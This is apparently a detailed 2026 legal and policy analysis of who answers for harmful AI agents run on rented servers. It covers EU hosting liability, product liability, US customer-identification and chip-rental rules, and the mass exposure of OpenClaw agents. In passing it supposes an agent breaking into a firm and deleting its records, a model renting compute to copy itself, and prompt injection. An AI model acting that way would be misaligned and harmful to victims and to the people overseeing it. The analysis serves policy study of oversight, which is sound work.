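The European Union's Digital Services Act (2022) makes a host's protection from liability depend on how it handles detailed reports. Hosts are not liable for what their customers store unless they know that it is illegal and fail to act. Under Cox, by contrast, knowledge alone does not make a provider in the United States liable for its customers' copyright infringement. The EU act applies to hosts anywhere in the world that have a significant number of customers in the EU or aim their business at it. Its examples of illegal content include child abuse images, online stalking and counterfeit goods. No court appears to have applied the act to a running AI agent.

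### From a notice to a decision

Article 6 exempts a host from liability for information it stores at a customer's request, as long as it has no actual knowledge of illegal activity or content. For damages claims, the host must also be unaware of facts that make the illegality apparent. Once it knows, it keeps the exemption only if it acts "expeditiously" to remove the content or disable access to it. The Act does not set a deadline in hours.

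A host that loses the exemption is liable only if the victim proves a claim under some other law, as with the American copyright safe harbour. Courts can order a host to stop an infringement even while the exemption applies, which is close to the "no-fault" injunction that Perlmutter mentioned to the US Senate.

Under Article 16, every host, however small, must give people an easy way to report illegal content electronically. The host should ask for an explanation of why the content is illegal, its exact electronic location, the sender's name and email address, and a statement of good faith. It must confirm receipt, decide in a timely and objective manner, and tell the sender what it decided.

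A notice counts as knowledge if a diligent host could recognise the illegality from it "without a detailed legal examination". A company therefore can't easily protect itself by leaving notices unread.

If a host suspends a customer's service or account over illegal content or a breach of the host's terms, Article 17 requires it to tell the customer the facts, the legal or contractual ground and how to challenge the decision. The host must explain by the day the restriction takes effect, so it may isolate a server first and explain later that day. Social networks and other online platforms must also run an internal appeals system. A host that only supplies infrastructure normally doesn't have to, so its customer may have to go to court to challenge the decision.

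Article 18 requires a host that suspects a crime threatening someone's life or safety to promptly inform the police or judicial authorities.

### Checks that a host may make but need not

Article 8 forbids governments from imposing a general duty on hosts to monitor what they store or transmit, or to actively look for signs of illegal activity. A member state's law therefore can't require every VPS host to watch its customers' agents.

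The ban on general monitoring still allows narrower orders. According to the law firm Matheson's *CJEU clarifies the limits of the hosting safe harbour for online platforms*, the EU's Court of Justice has confirmed that a duty to block illegal information already identified, or equivalent information, is not general monitoring. By that reasoning, an authority might order a host to block a known malicious add-on for agents, but not to judge what every agent is doing. Even blocking one add-on would be awkward for a VPS host, which normally doesn't inspect its customers' disks.

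A host may still search for illegal content voluntarily, and under Article 7 it does not lose the exemption solely for doing so diligently and in good faith. This removes only part of the incentive not to look, because a host that finds an agent in the middle of a break-in still has to act.

An exposed agent's open control interface is usually a security hole and not a crime if nobody has abused it, so a host that found a thousand such agents would not have to shut them down to keep its exemption. A general awareness that some customers run harmful agents does not count as knowledge either.

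Bulletproof hosts do not get the liability exemption, because the Act's introductory text denies it to any host that deliberately works with criminals, for example by advertising that its service suits illegal activities, as Virtualine did. A host does not lose the exemption merely by letting customers remain anonymous.

### Is an agent's attack stored information?

The Act defines hosting as storing information "provided by, and at the request of" a customer, and lists cloud computing as an example. Storing an agent's software, instructions and memory files for a customer fits this definition. Instructions to break into a company would probably be illegal content, because the term covers information that breaks the law "in relation to an activity".

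The attack fits less well because the commands come from a model in another company's data centre, and the server may send them out without saving them. Bassini and Palumbo raise a related problem with chatbots in Verfassungsblog's *Beyond Intermediaries* (2026). The user provides only the prompt and the AI system generates the answer, so the answer is hard to describe as the user's information. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between Search and Platform*, argue that ChatGPT is a hosting service anyway because it stores what users type and the customised versions they create.

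A VPS host has a better claim to the liability exemption than a chatbot company because its own systems did not write the agent's commands. The commands reached the server through a program the customer had installed, so a court would probably attribute them to the customer. This is less certain if nobody asked the agent to attack anyone.

The host could also argue that it only transmitted the attack. Article 4 protects a "mere conduit", a service that carries data without starting the transmission, choosing the recipient or changing the contents. Unlike a host, a conduit does not lose its exemption when it learns of illegal traffic. One company can provide both kinds of service, so a host might keep its protection for the packets an agent sends even after ignoring a report. The objection is that a rented server does more than carry data, and Article 6 refers to illegal "activity" as well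 as content.

If a court decided that an attack was neither stored nor transmitted information, the host would have no exemption from liability for it, but the rules on notices would not apply either. The host's liability to the victim would then depend on national law.

Reporting an agent is a smaller problem. An attacking agent may not have a web address, which Article 16 gives as an example of an exact location. But the article also allows other details suited to the type of hosting, and an IP address and exact times ought to be enough for a VPS.

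These details identify the server but not the instruction that caused the attack. The Act expects a host to act only against the specific illegal item, but the narrowest step a VPS host can take is often to isolate the whole server. A host willing to act could defend isolation as the mildest measure available, while a reluctant host could argue that it has no technical means of removing the item.

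### The accounting firm in Europe

Suppose the accounting firm from the American example is in Lyon and the host is in Frankfurt. When the agent breaks in on Monday, the host doesn't know about it and has no duty to monitor under Article 8, so Article 6 exempts it from liability. The firm's report that day includes the IP address, the times, log lines and a statement that nobody authorised the access, which is enough for a diligent host to recognise a crime. Article 16 now requires the host to confirm receipt, decide and tell the firm. If the host isolates the server on Tuesday, it probably keeps its exemption, and it must explain the decision to its customer that day under Article 17. If nobody reads the report and the agent returns on Friday to delete the records, the host has probably lost the exemption for Friday's damage, but not for Monday's theft. The firm would still have to win a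 negligence case under national law, and the host might argue that it was a mere conduit. Article 18 would not apply because deleting the firm's records does not threaten anyone's life, but it might apply if the agent had attacked a hospital.

### Court rulings on neutral hosts, 2025 and 2026

The hosting exemption is meant for neutral companies, so a host can't use it if it plays an active role that gives it knowledge of or control over its customers' information. In 2026 the Court of Justice interpreted both conditions in ways that matter for companies that manage agents.

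The first ruling concerned Coyote, a French driving app whose users warn each other about roadside checks. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Information society services* (2026), a company controls its users' information if its algorithm determines under what conditions, how and in which order to pass that information on. The company then loses the exemption, even if it never learns what a particular message contains.

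The second case arose from a fine that Italy's communications regulator, AGCOM, imposed on Google over gambling videos on YouTube. Google had reviewed the creators' channels before agreeing to share advertising revenue with them, and the court found that this review gave Google knowledge of the channels' content. Cowper-Coles and Mountain (2026) note in *The hosting defence* that this holds even if the review is automated and only checks whether the creators follow the platform's rules.

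Lawyers disagree about how much these rulings change. Conventus Law's *The end of the hosting defence as we know it* describes the defence as largely swept away. Matheson reads the rulings more narrowly, because a service can still index content and make basic recommendations without losing the defence. The narrower reading seems better supported, since the court distinguished indexing from control. Both cases were decided under an older directive, but the Digital Services Act kept the relevant wording.

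Both rulings pose little risk to a company that rents out empty servers. A host that runs a marketplace for agents, examines each one and takes a share of the revenue looks more like YouTube, and its safety review might count as knowledge of illegal content. The host could argue that Article 7 protects voluntary checks, and a court would have to decide whether the review was a search for illegal content or part of a business deal. A host that is no longer neutral would lose both the liability exemption and the protection of the ban on general monitoring, so national law could require it to monitor the agents it sells.

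A third ruling, Russmedia (December 2025), established that the exemption does not protect a company from its own obligations under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. A managed platform that keeps detailed logs of an agent's work may hold a lot of personal data, and the exemption would not protect the platform if it mishandled that data.

### Security duties under NIS2

NIS2, an EU cybersecurity directive, applies to medium-sized and large cloud providers, among others. It requires them to manage risks to the systems they use to provide their services. After learning of a significant incident, they must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72 hours.

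These duties mainly concern the host's own security. If an agent escapes from its VPS and reaches other customers' data, the host may well have to report the incident. If the agent attacks an outside company over an ordinary connection, the host's systems are still working normally, so it probably doesn't have to report the attack. The European Commission proposed amendments to NIS2 in November 2025, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reported in summer 2026 that they were still under negotiation.

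### When the host sells the agent itself

Deirdre Kilroy of the law firm Bird & Bird, writing for Conventus Law, warns hosts that their duties under the Digital Services Act can grow as they add managed services. The Act's rules apply to each service separately. A host that sells a preinstalled agent can still be exempt from liability for the customer's files, but not for default instructions it wrote itself. Whose brand is on the agent matters under the EU's AI Act and new Product Liability Directive.

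| What the host sells | Likely position under the Digital Services Act | Likely role under the AI Act | Likely role under the Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| An empty VPS on which the customer installs an agent | Exempt for the customer's files | None | None for the agent |
| A one-click installation under the developer's name | Exempt for the customer's files, but not for the host's own settings | Perhaps distributor | Distributor, or manufacturer after a substantial modification |
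| A managed agent under the host's own brand | The same, with more of its own settings to answer for | Provider | Manufacturer |

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that the AI Act does not define agents. The Act regulates the underlying model and the finished AI system separately. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) reproduces the Act's definitions of the two main roles. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, even for free. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. A shop that runs an agent on a VPS is therefore a deployer, but a hobbyist who runs one for personal use is not.

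A provider's duties depend on what the agent is for. The strictest rules cover high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, but the EU has postponed them through an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* gives the new start dates as December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for those built into products.

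An assistant that sorts email will rarely be high-risk, so a host that sells one under its own brand would mainly have to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI. Netskope's *Agents and the EU Act* quotes Commission guidelines that suggest measures such as a label at the top of an agent's emails. A label might help someone who gets a misleading message, but it would not help a company whose server the agent breaks into.

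The Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, according to a European Parliament summary. A manufacturer is liable for harm from a defect even if it was careful. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company becomes the manufacturer by developing an agent or selling it under its own brand. The directive does not cover free open-source software that people supply outside a business, so a host that sells an agent may be liable even if the volunteers who developed it are not.

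A host can also become the manufacturer of somebody else's agent. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, this happens to anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then makes it available. Removing the approval step before risky actions might count as a substantial modification, though changing a colour scheme is unlikely to.

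Suppose a host sells its own branded agent with the control interface open to the internet, and an intruder uses it to delete a customer's family photographs. The customer could claim compensation without proving that the host was negligent. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the host could not exclude this liability in its contracts with consumers. Januschewsky (2026) adds in *Neue Produkthaftung* that a manufacturer can also be liable for a missing security update while it still controls the software. This gives a managed platform, which installs updates itself, a strong reason to keep its agents patched.

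The accounting firm would get nothing under the directive, which covers injuries, psychological harm and the destruction of non-professional data, but only when the victim is a natural person. The directive does not cover lost money, so a private customer whose agent empties a bank account would get nothing for that loss either.

National parliaments also have to turn the directive into law by 9 December. According to Januschewsky, Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December. Until parliament passes one, victims in Austria generally can't use the directive directly against a private host.

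Another proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to sue over harm caused by someone's negligent use of AI, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025 (Bird & Bird, *AI Liability in light of the new 2024 PLD*). Jahangir (2026) writes in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that incidents involving agents have since revived the debate, but Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that lawmakers were split in October over bringing such rules back. For now, the firm in Lyon would have to rely on national negligence law.

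## Customer identification rules for cloud computing

The accounting firm's lawyers, whether in the United States or in Lyon, would first want to know who had rented the server. The host may not be able to tell them, because it can lawfully rent to someone who gave a false name. A know-your-customer (KYC) rule would require the host to verify a customer's identity before serving them. Banks have long worked under such rules. The US government has been trying to write one for cloud computing since 2021 and has not finished. In November 2026 it put a related rule into force, but that rule concerns Chinese companies that rent hundreds of AI chips.

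### The order of 2021 and the draft rule of 2024

Donald Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on 19 January 2021, the day before his first term ended. It responded to foreign hackers who rented servers from American companies and moved on before investigators could get the records. The order told the Commerce Department to propose a rule requiring American providers, expressly including those offering virtual private servers, to verify the identity of their foreign customers. The department could exempt providers that follow good practice in deterring abuse, so a host with an effective abuse desk might have avoided the identity checks.

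The department took three years to publish a draft, and by then large AI models had become a separate concern. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed identity checks for customers who rent enough computing power to develop the most advanced models. They preferred controls on rented chips to controls on sold ones because nobody can take back an exported chip, whereas a cloud provider sees how much computing power each customer uses and can cut it off at any time.

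Egan and Heim would set the threshold in total computing operations, which a provider can work out from the chip-hours it bills. For customers above it, the provider would gather information, look for fraud, keep records and tell the government about anyone who matched a high-risk profile.

President Biden's executive order on AI adopted much of this in October 2023, and the Commerce Department's draft rule of January 2024 was meant to carry out both orders. According to *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), the draft rule would also have required providers to report when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The report would have included the customer's name, address, means of payment, email addresses, telephone numbers and IP addresses.

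Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025. He left his own 2021 order in place, so the part of the draft that dealt with hackers and rented servers kept its legal basis. The draft had still not become binding by spring 2026, when *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reported that cloud providers had no binding obligation to verify their customers. The article mentions Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government and had used restricted Nvidia chips through Amazon's cloud. Reuters journalists found this in Chinese procurement documents.

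### The November 2026 rule on rented AI chips

Export controls had long restricted the sale of advanced chips to China, but not their rental. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs these controls within the Commerce Department, concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that they did not cover computing power provided through the cloud, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley. A Chinese company that could not buy a chip could therefore use one in another country's data centre. A rule published in the Federal Register in January 2026 required anyone in China who received certain chips under licence to use "rigorous" know-your-customer (KYC) procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using them remotely.

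The bureau's new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It is an interim final rule, which binds companies at once and lets the public comment afterwards. Companies now need a licence to export advanced AI chips, re-export them or transfer them within a country if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to certain customers (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). These customers are companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, and companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. There are more than 20 such countries, including China, Iran and North Korea. A Singaporean company therefore counts if it is a subsidiary of a Chinese company, but not if it is independent. The data centre can be anywhere (Stan, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data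 centres*, 2026).

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its top speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can carry out about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of roughly 15,800. The threshold is about 760 H100s, which is strict by earlier standards. A January 2025 rule, which the government never enforced, treated shipments of up to 26.9 million TPP a year to one recipient as too small to be a significant security risk, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*.

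The count covers one data centre, or several that share work and data over a network as a single system. It is less clear whether two Chinese customers with 400 H100s each would count together. Morrison Foerster refers to compute for "companies", while Wiley's summary refers to a single entity. Morrison Foerster suggests that the industry raise how the counting works during the comment period, which ends on 19 January 2027.

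A data centre must find out who its customers are and who owns them, directly or indirectly. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the rule's requirement for "robust due diligence". Not asking is a poor defence, because "knowledge" in US export law includes awareness that something is highly probable. If the data centre was already over the threshold when the rule appeared, it must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". If it takes on such customers later, it needs a licence for the change of use, even though it acquired the chips lawfully.

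The rules depend almost entirely on ownership and quantity. The function of the customer's software matters mainly for one exemption, which Stan describes as covering the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies.

### How far an ordinary agent is from the threshold

The server that Hall and colleagues recommend for OpenClaw has no graphics processor or advanced AI chip, so its TPP under the November rule is zero. The total would remain zero however many of these servers a host rented to Chinese companies.

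The model company uses AI chips to answer the agent. Suppose the rule counted those chips as the owner's. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, renting 760 H100s would cost about $1.1 million a month. With typical model fees of $20 to $60 a month per agent, an owner would need roughly 18,000 to 55,000 agents to spend that much. The actual number of agents needed would be higher, because the fees also pay for the model company's staff, research and profit.

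The agent is even further from the training thresholds. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and Biden's order required reports above 10^26. Ansari points out that these thresholds count only training, not use of the finished model. At the same assumed rent, $60 a month buys 30 hours on an H100, or about 10^20 operations at top speed. Even if the thresholds counted use, the agent would take roughly 78,000 years to reach 10^26.

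How much computing power someone uses is a reasonable guide to whether they are developing a dangerous model, because more capable models have generally needed more of it. But it poorly predicts which agent will break into an accounting firm, because guessing passwords and deleting records take very little computing, about as much as the same agent would use to sort email.

Egan and Heim deliberately exclude the use of finished models from their proposal. Heim and colleagues aim theirs at customers whose workloads cost tens of millions of dollars or more, and their definition of a compute provider leaves out services that offer access to ready-made models. Their proposal was therefore not designed for the small hosts and model APIs that ordinary agents depend on.

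Lowering the threshold would not help much, because a threshold low enough to include a four-euro server would include every customer of every host. The 2021 order, which had no compute threshold, is a better starting point for a rule about agents than anything since.

### Four roles for a compute provider

Heim and colleagues compare compute providers to airlines, which must maintain security plans, keep passenger records, check passengers' identities and sometimes refuse boarding. They derive four similar roles for providers. The table lists these roles alongside what a VPS host could do about agents.

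| Role | What it requires for large AI customers | Closest equivalent for agents on a VPS |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Physical and cyber security that protects models and data from theft | Keeping an intruder in one customer's server away from the others |
| Record keeper | High-level records of who used how much computing power | Keeping records of which customer had which IP address, and when |
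| Verifier | Checking customers' identity, certain activities and basic properties of their AI systems | Checking identity; perhaps detecting that a server runs an agent |
| Enforcer | Restricting or refusing service to customers who break the rules | Isolating or suspending the server |

Most hosts already do some of the work in the right-hand column, such as keeping records and suspending servers. Heim and colleagues give an AI system that spreads like a computer worm as an example of something a provider might disable. Hosts fall short as verifiers. They often don't know who their customers are, and the traffic experiments by Li and colleagues suggest that they would struggle to tell what an agent is doing.

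An identity check would solve only the first of these problems, but it would help in several ways. The accounting firm would know whom to sue, though the defendant might have no money. A criminal who wanted to run two hundred agents as two hundred apparently unrelated customers would need two hundred identities, and a stolen credit card might no longer be enough to open an account. If an intruder had hijacked the agent, the host could call the owner at a verified number, and a call would be harder to miss than the emails in the Mirai trial.

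Customer identification rules would also keep an agent from renting servers for itself. In a footnote, Egan and Heim imagine a model that seeks more computing power to copy itself. They want providers to verify that every customer is a legitimate legal entity. Some services already let customers skip identity checks, so the scenario no longer seems far-fetched.

Customer identification rules would not have stopped the agent on Monday. A verified customer's agent can be hijacked as easily as an anonymous customer's, and its model can make the same mistakes.

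### Privacy and the US Constitution

A government that makes providers collect information about their customers may also want to know what those customers are doing. Lu argues that the Constitution limits its power to find out. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all offer encryption with keys that only the customer holds. They also offer "confidential computing", in which the hardware isolates data while the server processes it, so that even the cloud company cannot read it.

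The Fourth Amendment protects people against unreasonable government searches. It does not normally apply to private companies, but Lu warns that a provider may count as the government's agent if it has no reason of its own to look at customers' data. She also argues that customers who encrypt their data can reasonably expect it to stay private. Records of how much computing power they used have weaker protection, because American courts often let the government obtain information that people have given to a company.

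Her other argument rests on the First Amendment. Courts have treated computer code as expression, so a law that forced providers to write decryption tools would probably compel speech. The government can probably require providers to report plain facts, such as how long a training run lasted, but it may not be able to require subjective judgements. The 2024 draft was vulnerable to this argument because it required providers to report models with dangerous capabilities without explaining how to recognise them.

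The contributor to Issues in Science and Technology replies that KYC gives the government no view of the private content in customers' accounts, and that nobody calls it surveillance when banks do it. This is a good answer for names and addresses. But banks must also report suspicious activity, which they can only notice by watching what customers do with their money, so the comparison is less reassuring than it sounds.

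By Lu's reasoning, a rule requiring VPS hosts to verify customers' names would probably survive a legal challenge, but one requiring them to read agents' memory files would be vulnerable, at least where the customer had encrypted the files. Voluntary checks fall between the two. A host that looks for outgoing DDoS attacks because they clog its network is acting for its own reasons, so it is hard to describe the host as the government's agent.

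Identity checks have drawbacks even if they are constitutional. Some customers, such as a journalist who runs a site for sources, have honest reasons to stay anonymous. A host that keeps copies of passports also becomes a more attractive target for data theft.

### Small hosts, resellers and borrowed names

If an employee who costs a host €24 an hour spends ten minutes checking a new customer's documents, the check costs €4, which is a month's rent for a small server. Software would be cheaper, but the host would also have to pay for checks on people who turn out to be frauds or give up halfway through. A large company can spread the cost of a checking system over millions of customers, so a strict rule would probably drive some small hosts out of business.

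Heim and colleagues expect little effect on competition, because their measures apply only to providers with large-scale AI infrastructure and to very large customers. A rule meant to reach agents would have to cover small hosts too, so that reasoning doesn't apply to it. A government could instead require checks only when a customer asks for something riskier, such as a tenth server or permission to send mail directly. It could also revive the 2021 exemption for hosts that are good at deterring abuse, which would give hosts a financial reason to read their abuse reports.

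Resellers are harder to deal with. If a company rents a thousand servers and sublets them, the host can check the company's papers thoroughly and still know nothing about the people who use the servers. The 2021 order already named foreign resellers as a way for attackers to avoid detection. The November 2026 rule includes a question about the ultimate parent company, which is meant to identify who is behind an intermediary, but customers could still avoid the threshold by splitting their rentals. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s in each of two unconnected data centres, and each group of chips would stay below the threshold at about 11 million TPP. Egan and Heim foresaw this kind of evasion and wrote that providers would have to cooperate with each other and with the government to limit it.

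Splitting up a group of agents is much easier than splitting up a training run, because each agent needs only one cheap server. A criminal could also pay other people to sign up in their own names, much as money launderers use mules to get around banks' identity checks.

A determined customer could also choose a host in a country without such a rule. Heim and colleagues say the success of their scheme depends on many countries adopting it. The United States can impose the November rule on data centres abroad because their operators want American AI chips, and it has threatened import restrictions, among other measures, against countries that tolerate evasion. It has no comparable leverage over a foreign company that rents out ordinary servers.

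### Checks while the model is in use

Ansari's taxonomy, published in September 2026, starts from a problem that training thresholds miss. A model of modest ability can become a powerful agent without new training once somebody gives it tools, a memory and permission to keep working. Ansari therefore looks for things that companies could check during use, and groups them into monitoring, verification and enforcement.

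When an agent runs on a VPS, the model company is best placed to do most of these checks. It knows which account is paying and can look for one customer spreading requests over many accounts. It can also monitor the reasoning that some models write out before they act, which may reveal that an agent is planning to break into something. Other techniques are meant to prove which model is producing the answers, in case a reseller lies about it. A managed platform can control the agent while it runs, as GatorClaw does with its approval step, but an ordinary VPS host can do hardly any of this.

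Ansari finds that fifteen of the twenty mechanisms use technology already in production, but this score records only that a company sells the underlying technology. A mechanism can score well even if a skilled opponent could get around it. According to Ansari's analysis, the high readiness holds only when the company running the model cooperates and its users have low or medium ability. None of the twenty is adequate against a state that runs the model itself. The scoring also involves some guesswork. A second rater scored seven of the mechanisms and disagreed by one point on two.

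Identity checks are also harder for model use than for training. A company that trains a large model is one conspicuous customer with a long contract, whereas a model API receives enormous numbers of small requests, many of them from programs. Monitoring those requests intrudes more on privacy than recording the length of a training run. For example, the prompts of an agent that manages an inbox contain its owner's mail.

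An agent's owner can run a downloadable model without involving the company that made it, and can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Ansari cites work arguing that capable downloadable models have made control through a few large clouds partly obsolete. Controls outside the model can still work after such retraining. For example, a host can suspend an agent's server whichever model the agent uses.

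The objection is strongest for agents that run at home, where no host can check the owner's identity. Running a capable downloaded model on a rented machine usually requires a graphics processor, which a four-euro server does not have. One H100 is far below the November threshold, but at $2 an hour it costs about $1,440 a month. That is enough revenue to justify a host spending ten minutes on checking the customer's identity.

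## OpenClaw, 2026: one-click hosting and exposed agents

A host earns a few dollars a month from an ordinary agent, far less than from renting out an H100. In early 2026, hosts began competing for that business by selling servers with an agent already installed. Hosts that had only rented out machines now also chose the agent's version, its settings and how people could reach it over the internet.

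### How quickly hosts began selling OpenClaw

Nearly all of these products contained OpenClaw, which the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published in November 2025. The program can use its owner's email, calendar, files and browser, and add-ons called skills let it do other tasks. Steinberger renamed it twice in January 2026, from Clawdbot to Moltbot after the AI company Anthropic raised trademark concerns, and then to OpenClaw. That same week, the number of copies visible from the internet rose from about 1,000 to more than 21,000, according to *OpenClaw in the Wild* by Censys, a company that scans the internet for connected machines.

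Tencent Cloud was the first large host to offer a one-click installer for OpenClaw, on its small-server service, Lighthouse. DigitalOcean followed a couple of days later, according to Briefly's *Clouds rush to deliver OpenClaw-as-a-service offerings*. DigitalOcean's tutorial, *How to Run OpenClaw with DigitalOcean's One-Click Deploy* (Dugan, 2026), appeared on 29 January, so Tencent probably started around 27 January. Alibaba Cloud had a version in 19 regions by early February. Amazon added OpenClaw to Lightsail, its small-server service, on 4 March, and by spring the web hosts Hostinger, Bluehost and HostGator were selling it too.

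Most of these hosts charged very little. webhosting.today gives starting prices of $3.85 a month at Bluehost and HostGator with a two-year commitment, and $5.99 at Hostinger. Alibaba's price was $4 according to Briefly, although Justin See, writing for Alibaba Cloud, advertised OpenClaw from $8. Tencent Cloud's *Lighthouse Special Offers* promoted a first server for $10.08 a year, or 84 cents a month, next to an advertisement for OpenClaw. DigitalOcean charged $24 a month at launch because smaller servers had run out of memory during development, but it cut the price to $12 within two weeks.

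On 30 January, DigitalOcean published an engineer's account of the project that lists speed as the first priority and additional security as the second.

### Who patches, isolates and watches the agent

These products differ in how much work the host does for the customer. Many use software, usually Docker, to run OpenClaw in a container, which separates it from the rest of the server.

| Design | Example | Who patches OpenClaw | Who isolates it | Who watches outgoing traffic |
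|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare VPS | Hetzner, about €4 a month | Customer | Customer | Customer, if anyone |
| Managed VPS with one-click installation | HostGator, $3.85 a month | Customer | Host, with a container | Customer, if anyone |
| Hardened image, a ready-made installation with stricter security settings | DigitalOcean, $12 a month | Host for new servers, customer afterwards | Host, with a container | Customer, if anyone |
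| Managed platform | Bluehost's GatorClaw | Host | Host | Nobody intercepts it |
| Short-lived container | Cloudflare's Moltworker, $5 a month plus usage | Customer | Cloudflare's sandbox, which discards the container after each task | Customer, if anyone |

DigitalOcean's image is a good example of the protections a host can set up in advance. It puts a separate program in front of OpenClaw to encrypt connections and log requests. Visitors need a token, a secret code that the installation generates for each server, and the owner must approve every new device. The server also blocks addresses that repeatedly fail to log in and automatically installs operating system security updates.

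OpenClaw itself doesn't update the same way. In February, DigitalOcean added a script that updates a server in one step, but the customer has to run it. A new customer gets the latest version DigitalOcean has prepared, while someone who bought a server in January and forgot about it may still be running January's version.

OpenClaw needed many security repairs. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) counts 470 security advisories (published descriptions of flaws) between 31 January and 15 April, an average of more than six a day. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) puts the total at 602 by 15 May. One update can fix many flaws, but webhosting.today says most customers on managed VPS plans don't follow the advisories at all.

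Containers also offer only limited protection. They can stop an agent from damaging the server's other files, but an agent that manages email still needs access to the inbox, and an intruder who controls the agent gets the same access. Moltworker makes it harder for an intruder to stay because each task starts in a fresh container, but it keeps the agent's settings and memory in separate storage, so a harmful instruction saved there could return with the next task. Cloudflare describes Moltworker as a proof of concept, and running it takes more technical skill than most customers of a $4 plan have.

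Outgoing traffic gets the least attention, although an agent's attack on somebody else would appear there. Bluehost told webhosting.today that GatorClaw does not intercept this traffic or check thoroughly for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions for the agent in a web page or message. NVIDIA's NemoClaw, announced in March, adds limits on network access that operate separately from the agent, which should make them harder for a hijacked agent to switch off. By June DigitalOcean was also offering NemoClaw as a one-click installation, but its *NemoClaw (Alpha)* (2026) recommends this early version only for development and testing.

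### How many agents strangers could reach

An exposed instance is a running copy of agent software whose control interface anyone on the public internet can reach. Researchers can count them from outside because OpenClaw's control page has a recognisable title and icon.

Censys searched for two of the page titles on 31 January and found 21,639 instances. Three days later, the security company Hunt.io reported about 17,500 in *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (2026). SecurityScorecard, which rates companies' security, first searched by title and found 24,034. It then searched by icon and found 40,214 instances at 28,663 IP addresses, according to Techzine's *Over 40,000 OpenClaw agents vulnerable*. Its count rose to over 135,000 the same month, according to *More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances exposed to internet in latest vibe-coded disaster*.

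Two figures from late March are even further apart. CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) counted 63,070 in Censys data from 31 March. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying agents, cites a figure of about 500,000.

| Date in 2026 | Source | Method | Exposed instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Censys | Two page titles | 21,639 |
| 3 February | *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* | Three page titles, all ports | About 17,500 |
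| Early February | SecurityScorecard | Page icon | 40,214 |
| February | SecurityScorecard | Running count | Over 135,000 |
| Late March | *ASTELD* | "Live checks" | About 500,000 |
| 31 March | CyberDesserts | Several signs of the software, four ports | 63,070 |

CyberDesserts has only weak evidence for its conclusion that exposure fell by about 53% between February and the end of March because owners had patched their servers or closed them off. Its search covered only four ports, and all but 65 of the instances it found were on port 18789, OpenClaw's usual one. In February, Hunt.io had found only 47.3% of instances on that port, with most of the others on the ordinary web ports 80 and 443. If that share still held on 31 March, the full count would have been about 133,000, nearly the same as SecurityScorecard's February figure, so exposure may not have fallen at all.

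The figure of 500,000 is harder to explain. Some of the gap could come from running totals that include servers no longer online, which made a large difference in the year-long Ollama study. One address can also host several instances.

These totals count exposed instances, whether or not anyone could take them over. Censys found that most of the control pages it could see required a token. DigitalOcean's image deliberately puts the control page on the internet, behind a token and device approval, so a search by page title would probably count it as exposed. A better measure of danger is SecurityScorecard's finding that 12,812 of the 40,214 instances, about 32%, had flaws that could let an attacker run programs on the server. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports that SecurityScorecard also linked 549 of the instances to earlier breaches.

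The scans agree much more closely on where the agents were hosted. Hunt.io looked up 2,500 of the addresses and found 98.6% on hosting networks. DigitalOcean had 35.2% of the sample, Alibaba 26.4% and Tencent 12.3%, about 74% in total. SecurityScorecard put Alibaba's share at 45%. In the March data, Tencent had 14,000 instances, Alibaba about 12,000 and Baidu 5,400, together half the total. A handful of companies could therefore have contacted the owners of most exposed agents. Hunt.io pointed this out on 3 February and suggested that the hosting companies' abuse departments notify their customers.

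### The setting that exposed them

SecurityScorecard blamed OpenClaw's default setting of 0.0.0.0, which makes a program accept connections on all of a machine's network interfaces, including any connected to the internet. But Censys wrote that OpenClaw by default accepts connections only from the machine it runs on.

OpenClaw's documentation page *Network exposure* suggests how both could be right. On an ordinary computer, OpenClaw accepts only local connections unless the owner changes the setting. Inside a container, it defaults to 0.0.0.0, because otherwise even the server running the container couldn't reach it. Whether strangers can connect then depends on whether someone has linked the container's port to the server's public address. The documentation describes the software as of autumn 2026, so older versions may have behaved differently.

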